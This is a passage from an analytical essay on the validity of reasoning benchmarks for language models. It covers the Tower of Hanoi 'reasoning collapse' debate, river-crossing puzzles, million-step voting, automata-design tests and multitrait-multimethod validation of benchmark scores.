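The first objection was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limit. Lawsen's original calculation assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves after every move, which models don't do. Under that assumption, a model would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. At ten tokens per move, a single list takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12. Lawsen admits in the revised version that the models failed well before they reached the limit.

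A fallback objection to the claim that reasoning collapses is that models choose to stop. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures with many disks, and perhaps some of the decline in how much working models write out. It doesn't explain a wrong move around move 40, because the moves a model writes before stopping early would still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues make this reply, which is convincing for the puzzle sizes at which accuracy fell. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

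Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to give a reliable figure. The result is plausible, but asking for a program changes the construct, as using code did with letter-string analogies. The recursive program is a standard textbook example, so a model can produce it from memory. A correct program shows that the model has the procedure available in some form, whereas the original task tested whether it could carry the procedure out.

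In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy didn't improve. They found this surprising, because following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. It is much less surprising if the models already knew the procedure and were failing to execute it. To answer that objection, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no gain. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do the whole search, so the control provides little evidence about whether models can follow a known solution.

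### River crossings with no solution

For River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat in puzzles with up to three pairs and a three-person boat in larger puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that the puzzle has no solution with a three-person boat and more than five pairs. The original study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure, so a model that correctly said "impossible" would have scored zero.

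The revised Apple paper leaves these puzzles out, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. This understates the problem, since the puzzle can't be solved at that size. The paper reasonably adds that its main finding doesn't depend on these puzzles, because the models already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth.

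This is the strongest reply in the revised paper. A model that can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi shouldn't fail within four crossings because of small, independent slips. One of the published examples hints at what else went wrong. In a puzzle with two pairs, Claude wrote that "the constraint is not clear to me" and then rejected a legal crossing. A comprehension check of the kind Wu and colleagues used, such as asking whether a given group may stand on the bank together, would have shown how many failures began with a misread rule.

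Not all reasoning models of the time failed this way, either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each of a range of solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with a three-person boat and four or, especially, five pairs.

The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is over, so every actor stays with their agent. This takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs, and needs no search. With five pairs and three seats, the solver has to split pairs up, and few sequences work. Shojaee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't allow comparisons between different puzzles, and say they use it to follow a model's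 behaviour within one puzzle. But even within River Crossing, a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats can be much easier than one with five pairs and three seats.

The goal in Blocks World was also ambiguous. Shojaee and colleagues describe it as finding the minimum number of moves, but their checking program accepted any valid solution. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest plan is far harder than finding a reasonably short one. A model that followed the instruction to minimize moves may have done extra work that did not affect its score.

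### Does removing randomness answer the objection?

Language models normally pick each token at random from the likely ones, and critics suggested that this randomness derails long answers. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. It still failed the Tower of Hanoi, now from eight disks up instead of nine. In Blocks World it failed from four blocks up, though with random sampling it had solved 44.1% at four blocks.

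This shows that random sampling isn't the main cause, but it doesn't refute the argument from compounding error. A model without randomness can still be wrong about some fraction of positions, and it will encounter more of them in a longer solution. The test also provides very little data. The Tower of Hanoi has one starting position and one goal for each number of disks, so 25 attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical. The Blocks World puzzles also follow a fixed pattern for each N.

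Having only one Tower of Hanoi item per size also weakens one of the study's reasons for using the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but the complete solutions for three or four disks are in print in many places, and a model could recall them. The researchers say that standard solutions to all four puzzles are likely to be in the training data. They also suggest that models did badly at River Crossing because the models had seen few large examples. If that is right, the puzzles measure familiarity with the task to an unknown extent.

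### One move at a time

If the length of the answer causes the errors, models should do better when they write only a few moves at once. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asking for the next few moves, and then starting a new prompt from the position it had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at around eight. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a record of the game did worse, struggling from four disks. The two copies seldom broke the rules, and most often failed by moving disks back and forth without making progress.

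*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model moved one disk at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models also had the full history of their moves, so they didn't need to keep track of the disks themselves. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they also got stuck in loops. Each condition was run only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

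These results count against the view that output length was the only obstacle. They don't show that the models failed the original task for lack of reasoning, because working from the middle of a puzzle is a different task. A solver who starts from the beginning can follow the alternating pattern, but one who sees only a position has to work out where it falls in the solution and which direction the smallest disk was moving. The earlier moves would provide this information only if the solver had been following the pattern. Almost every position allows three legal moves, and a wrong move is usually legal, so a solver who has lost track of the pattern usually can't tell from the rules that a move is wrong.

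### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) removed that difficulty. The team completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

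At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than one in 10^455. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the system completes the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong.

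Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this tests execution, because the strategy was in the prompt. The score is also for a system that includes a vote-counting program, so it is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone. In a preliminary measurement, however, several models' error rates on single moves hardly changed as the number of disks increased. More disks therefore don't make a move much harder for these models when they get the strategy and start each move afresh. This makes it more likely that Claude's moves became less reliable because its answer was long.

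Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making errors on the same steps. When GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini the best strategy for each puzzle and one step per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. On those few steps, the wrong answer is the most likely one, so adding votes doesn't correct it.

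| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The last column gives the results of Pushkin and Abbé's own method. When answers differ, the method prompts the model to predict eight steps ahead from the current position and the previous one, then combines the predictions.

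A small model can thus make a million moves in one puzzle while a reasoning model gets stuck within 200 in another, which is hard to reconcile with move count as a measure of difficulty. The reasoning model usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one R from a long row of identical Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add a B. Copying the board is an auxiliary demand, like counting along a reordered alphabet. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers so that no two look alike, but they haven't tested it. If numbering eliminated the errors, most of the failures in this version of Checker Jumping would have been copying errors.

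### Tests of newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were the most stable models on River Crossing.

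The researchers reasoned that as the puzzles got harder, a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on rules of thumb should fail abruptly. They saw abrupt failures and inferred that the models relied on rules of thumb. But their paper also gives the formula for compounding error, which predicts that a model following a perfect algorithm with occasional slips would fail abruptly too. An abrupt drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi therefore can't show which kind of model produced it.

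GPT-5 Pro's results are a further reason for doubt. It failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi but did better than the other models on Checker Jumping and on logical formulas with many interacting conditions. This pattern would be odd if all these puzzles mainly measured one reasoning ability. It is less odd if the Tower of Hanoi mainly measures whether a model will write out a long, repetitive list without a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld results show that newer models can do that in other settings.

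### What a Tower of Hanoi score can measure

A Tower of Hanoi score is reasonable evidence of how reliably a model can follow a known procedure over many steps without help. This is worth measuring because *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) still finds sustained execution to be a central bottleneck for the strongest models on long computer tasks. Execution is also part of reasoning as defined here, since steps that work only for five disks wouldn't count as a general method. But a long solution doesn't require more insight than a short one, and the score doesn't measure whether a model can find a procedure for a puzzle it doesn't know. The failure at eight disks is therefore evidence about only one part of reasoning, which is too little to support the claim that reasoning as a whole collapses.

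Reporting the error rate per move for each number of disks would be more informative than all-or-nothing accuracy. A constant rate would suggest ordinary slips, while a rising rate would need further controls to interpret. Starting from random positions would also help, because eight disks have 6,561 legal arrangements, and solutions from most of them have probably not been published.

Researchers could test whether a model can find a procedure by changing the rules while keeping the solution short. For example, if disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, a disk going from the first peg to the third must stop at the middle one, so the usual solution becomes illegal. The new solution takes 3^N − 1 moves for N disks, which is 26 for three disks. A model that makes hundreds of correct moves under the ordinary rules should manage 26 if length is its only problem. Mathematicians already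 know this variant, so a model may still succeed partly because the puzzle is familiar. If a model showed that it understood the new rule but kept moving disks straight from the first peg to the third, it would be following a habit from the ordinary puzzle.

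## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the studies changed a puzzle, recorded how scores changed, and inferred how the model had been getting its answers. The table lists each inference with the best competing explanation and the control that tested that explanation.

| Case | Change | Authors' conclusion | Strongest rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word stems (people) | Use or avoid the listed words | Recollection and automatic influence contribute separately | The two are correlated, which distorts the estimates | Instructions that discourage producing a word first and then checking it |
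| Altered riddles | A few words, to remove the trick | Models give memorized answers | Models take the new wording for a slip | None yet |
| SimpleLogic | How the program samples problems | BERT learned cues instead of deduction | One kind of problem is harder | Training on each kind |
| Unfamiliar rules | Number base, list numbering and others | Models rely partly on procedures for the usual rules | The new rules are harder | Comparing base 9 with base 16 |
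| Letter strings | Order of the alphabet | GPT-3 may have learned from similar problems | Models are bad at counting along a list | Letting GPT-4 run code |
| Blocksworld | Names of actions and objects | GPT-4 matches patterns | Meaningless names are harder to work with | None with people |
| Language puzzles | Spelling | Models draw on knowledge of the language | The new spelling is awkward for anyone | A randomized trial with people |
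| Knights and Knaves | Statements, wording or roles | Models memorize but also learn to reason | An unreliable solver fails some variants anyway | The same changes to puzzles held back from training |
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers | Models may only imitate reasoning | The variants have larger numbers | Regression on number size, and programs that do the arithmetic |
| Tower of Hanoi | Number of disks | Reasoning collapses | Small errors add up over many moves | One move per prompt |

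The changes differ in how much familiarity they remove. New names and numbers in a school mathematics problem mainly prevent a model from recalling that specific item, because the type of problem is still familiar. A reordered alphabet or an unusual number base also makes familiar procedures less useful. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi does little to reduce familiarity, since the same well-known method works for ten disks as for three.

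The most convincing controls changed what the solver had been exposed to while keeping the items comparable. Jacoby's team could do this, and so could researchers who trained their own models on SimpleLogic or Knights and Knaves. Researchers who test a finished commercial model usually have to change the test instead. For letter strings, school mathematics and the Tower of Hanoi, other teams ran the main controls after the original studies came out. Each time, they found that counting, arithmetic or the length of the answer had probably contributed to the errors.

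### Five causes of one drop

An accuracy drop can combine lost item recall, lost task familiarity, added difficulty, auxiliary demands and sampling error, and a researcher can't work out how much each contributed from the size of the drop alone. Suppose two models each get 90% of the original items right and 60% of the variants. The table shows how many points each cause might contribute to each model's 30-point drop.

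| Cause | Model A | Model B | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost item recall | 20 | 2 | New items of the original kind that are equally hard |
| Lost task familiarity | 4 | 4 | Changes that are equally hard but more common |
| Added difficulty | 3 | 12 | Solvers to whom both versions are new |
| Auxiliary demands | 2 | 11 | A tool that takes over the demand |
| Sampling error | 1 | 1 | More items |
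| Total drop | 30 | 30 | |

New items of the same kind as the originals would best distinguish these models. Since neither model would have stored answers to them, model A should score about 70% and model B about 88%. GSM1k used newly written problems for this purpose in school mathematics. If the auxiliary demand were arithmetic, a calculator would raise model A's score on the variants by 2 points and model B's by 11.

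One point of sampling error is optimistic for a test with only 100 items of each kind.

Adding up the causes is also a simplification, because they interact. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 40% of the originals and, independently, can work out 80% of them. It gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88% right. On the variants, which are new and harder, recall doesn't help and the model can work out only 60%, so its score drops by 28 points. Losing recall alone would lower the score by 8 points and the added difficulty alone would lower it by 12, which add up to only 20.

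The share of the drop that comes from lost recall depends on how hard the compared items are. On new items as easy as the originals, the model would score 80%, so losing its stored answers lowers its score by 8 points. On items as hard as the variants, stored answers would have raised its score from 60% to 76%, so losing them lowers it by 16 points. A claim that memorization explains a certain share of a drop therefore needs to state which comparison it uses.

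A model's wrong answers can be more informative than the size of its drop in accuracy. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, gives examples of the new rules, and counts how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules. Even a fairly large model, Qwen2.5 32B, did so more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the model was falling back on ordinary arithmetic, since difficulty alone wouldn't favor that particular error.

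*MemoReason* (2026) found a different pattern of errors. It pairs questions about factual documents with fictitious versions that have the same structure. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the fictitious versions, but the wrong answers rarely matched the real facts. Familiar content apparently helped the models in some way other than supplying the answer.

Researchers can also combine two changes for which recall and reasoning predict opposite results, as in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026). If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that recalls the answer should repeat the old one, while a model that reasons should change its answer. If the question is only paraphrased, the model that recalls may fail, while the one that reasons should still be right.

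Controls for difficulty depend on how researchers measure it. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) examined whether models did worse on changed GSM8K questions because most of the changes added a step. Models were much less accurate on one group of changed questions with three steps than on originals with seven, so the extra step is unlikely to be the main cause. But the number of steps doesn't capture awkward wording, which could also make the changed questions harder.

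### Seen and unseen problems in the theory of computation

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) attributed some especially large drops to memorization. They asked three models to design finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton needs only two states to accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's.

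The seen set had 90 problems from textbooks and public course materials. The unseen set had 180 new problems, of which people wrote 60 and a program derived 120 from random automata. The models also answered 50 questions about definitions and properties as a check on basic knowledge, and got all of them right. The table shows their percentage accuracy at designing automata.

| Model | Seen | Unseen | Drop |
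|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2 | 20.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 29.3 | 55.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89.5 | 59.1 | 30.4 |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks "primarily reflects memorization rather than compositional reasoning". The drops on unseen problems are too large to be chance, and memorized solutions may well have helped with the seen problems. But the unseen problems also differ from the seen ones in other ways.

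The unseen problems are probably harder than the seen ones. One seen problem asks for an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a. All three models solved it but failed on an unseen counterpart that requires an a in the fourth-to-last place and forbids bb anywhere before an a. The smallest complete automaton has eight states for the seen problem and 17 for the unseen one, although Shelat and colleagues say that both require similar reasoning. They treat 13 or more states as a sign of a hard problem and rate 74 of the 180 unseen problems as hard. They give no such ratings for the seen problems, so nobody can compare accuracy on seen and unseen problems of equal difficulty.

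The answer format added auxiliary demands. Models had to write out every transition in a strict data format within 4,000 tokens, and larger automata need longer answers. They also couldn't show their working. Even with the prompt labelled "chain of thought", they had to think step by step internally and output only the finished automaton. Scores were slightly lower with this prompt, but that is weak evidence about whether written reasoning would help.

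Some of the new problems are also unclear. One lists the syrups that make up three flavours of juice and asks for an automaton that accepts "a particular flavor", without specifying which one.

The models' corrections are evidence of some ability beyond recall. As a first hint, Shelat and colleagues showed Grok strings that its automata had handled wrongly, and Grok then corrected 53% of its failures on hard problems. A memorized solution to another problem would be of little use in making these corrections.

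The reported scores don't match the stated numbers of problems, either. No whole number of right answers out of 90 gives 84.2%, 85.0% or 89.5%, and none out of 180 gives the unseen scores. Some items were apparently missing from the calculations.

Shelat and colleagues could test their explanation by generating new automata with as many states as those in the seen set and describing them in the same style. If accuracy still fell by 30 points or more, the model's inability to rely on memorization would be a much more plausible cause.

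### When accuracy does not drop

A model that does equally well on originals and variants may still depend on memory. It may use a learned shortcut that works for both, such as adding the last two terms of a sequence. It may recognize the original despite the new names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in four of the eight renamed planning domains. Developers may also have trained it on the variants, since a reordered alphabet is public, as are programs that generate school mathematics and Knights and Knaves problems.

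Different effects can also cancel out. If a model loses ten points because it can't use stored answers but gains ten because the variants are easier, its score stays the same. This could realistically happen, since people found the altered riddles much easier than the originals. A model also loses no points if it can work out the answers it would otherwise have recalled.

An unchanged score is therefore most informative when the variants are new, equally hard, and different enough that the usual habits give wrong answers.

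### Several constructs and several methods

A comparison of originals and variants usually covers one construct and one kind of puzzle. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a broader check in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every test score reflects both the construct the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods and compare the correlations. Evidence is convergent if different tests of one construct agree, and discriminant if they agree less with tests of other constructs.

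Campbell and Fiske illustrate the problem with 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on the method than on courtesy.

To apply this to puzzles, suppose researchers want to measure two constructs, finding a rule and carrying out a known rule. They test each with number sequences and letter strings, which gives four tests, and run all four on a large group of models. The correlations might look like this:

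| | Numbers, finding | Numbers, carrying out | Letters, finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, carrying out | .45 | | |
| Letters, finding | .70 | .30 | |
| Letters, carrying out | .25 | .65 | .40 |

The correlations of .70 and .65 are convergent evidence, because each is between two tests of the same construct from different puzzle families. The discriminant evidence is that they are higher than .30 and .25, where the tests share neither construct nor family, and higher than .45 and .40, where the tests share only the family. Campbell and Fiske add that the constructs should be related in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three constructs.

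If .70 and .65 were swapped with .45 and .40, a model's score at finding number rules would predict its score at carrying them out better than it predicted its score at finding letter rules. The tests would then mostly measure how well models handle each family of puzzles, perhaps because they had been trained on it. If all six correlations were about .70, the results would give no reason to distinguish the constructs.

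A good matrix can still be misleading. If some developers had trained their models on rule-finding puzzles with both numbers and letters, scores on those two tests would agree because of the shared practice. The methods need to be independent, meaning that training for one doesn't also prepare a model for the other.

Another difficulty is that random error lowers the observed correlations between tests, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. If two constructs truly correlate at .70 and each test has a reliability of .60, the observed correlation will be about .42. A short puzzle test may therefore seem to lack convergent evidence just because it has too few items. Marsh and colleagues use several measures for each combination of construct and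 method, correct for error, and test Campbell and Fiske's criteria statistically. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students, with five attributes measured in five school subjects.

They also point out that something one researcher treats as part of the method may be the construct another wants to measure. In puzzle studies, for example, familiarity with a puzzle family could be worth measuring in its own right.

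*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied Campbell and Fiske's logic to 53 models. Model rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed with those from knowledge benchmarks about as much as they agreed with one another. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the scoring format predicted agreement better than the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. A strong correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that either measures reasoning in particular. This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in models, because the analysis did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise both.

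Some items also have misleading labels. *Measuring AI Reasoning* cites a benchmark question, filed under logical fallacies, that asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. A reader who has never seen the term can hardly work it out by reasoning.

### Estimating capabilities from thousands of models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate the capabilities behind benchmark scores. The data were the public leaderboard scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. These multiple-choice tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

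Psychologists often explain a large set of scores by a few factors, unobserved quantities that each affect several scores. With language models, this tends to produce one dominant factor that follows model size, meaning the number of parameters. Statistical models used in computer science, by contrast, take size into account but leave out measurement error. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both:

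capability = weight × log(model size) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

A loading indicates how strongly a capability affects a task. The error term covers quirks of a single task, such as confusing wording. The transformation allows for guessing and for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. Apart from two constants for each task, it is

log((s − c) / (1 − s)),

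where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two options and 75% accuracy, this gives log(0.25/0.25) = 0, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

An ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model produced three main factors, which Kearns interprets as simple counting and parsing (41%), judgements about meaning together with some reasoning (36%), and keeping track of several steps (14%). Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

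The results don't fully support that conclusion. A version with transformed scores but no information about size also had three main factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, whether or not the model included size. Adding size improved the statistics that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened the other measures of fit.

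Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict scores on a new task. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated its loadings from the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the best existing method and 3.561 for size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

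Kearns acknowledges that the analysis cannot establish causes and covers only one benchmark. The analysis also doesn't separate reasoning from memorization. BIG-Bench Hard is public, so a capability that grows with model size could also come from larger models having memorized more of its answers.

Another problem is that the 4,395 models are not independent, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one further or by merging several. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the performance of 2,934 models from the same leaderboard. The correlation between predicted and actual performance rose by up to 7 to 10 percentage points when they used information about which models descended from which. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that 21 public models with the same Llama architecture came from only six trained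 from scratch.

Kearns treats each model as a separate observation, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The leaderboard lists 64 architectures. If the 4,395 models formed 64 equal families and scores within a family correlated at 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 126 independent models. An earlier study that Kearns describes reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* estimated the uncertainty in its correlations by resampling whole families of models, which better reflects how few independent models there are.

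### Proofs of open problems

Some of the best evidence that AI systems can reason now comes from tasks other than puzzles. In November 2026, for example, an AI system built on a language model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory.

There was no known proof for the system to memorize, so item recall cannot explain the result. A lucky guess is also implausible, because every step of a proof has to be right. The result therefore refutes the claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. Task familiarity may still have contributed a lot, because the system had presumably learned a great deal of mathematics, and new proofs usually rely on known results and techniques.

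A puzzle's validity depends on what produces the scores on it, so the proof doesn't validate any particular puzzle. A model that can prove a new theorem may still answer a famous riddle from memory. The proof is more useful for interpreting failures. If the same model did badly on a puzzle that supposedly measures general reasoning, researchers would have good reason to look for an auxiliary demand or a misread rule before concluding that it couldn't reason.

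The proof also isn't evidence about every model. Most of the GSM-Symbolic results, for instance, came from small models from 2024, and a proof by a much newer system is little evidence of how those models got their answers. A single success also doesn't show how often the system fails. A score on 100 puzzles counts the failures, but an announcement of a proof doesn't show how many other problems the system tried and could not solve.
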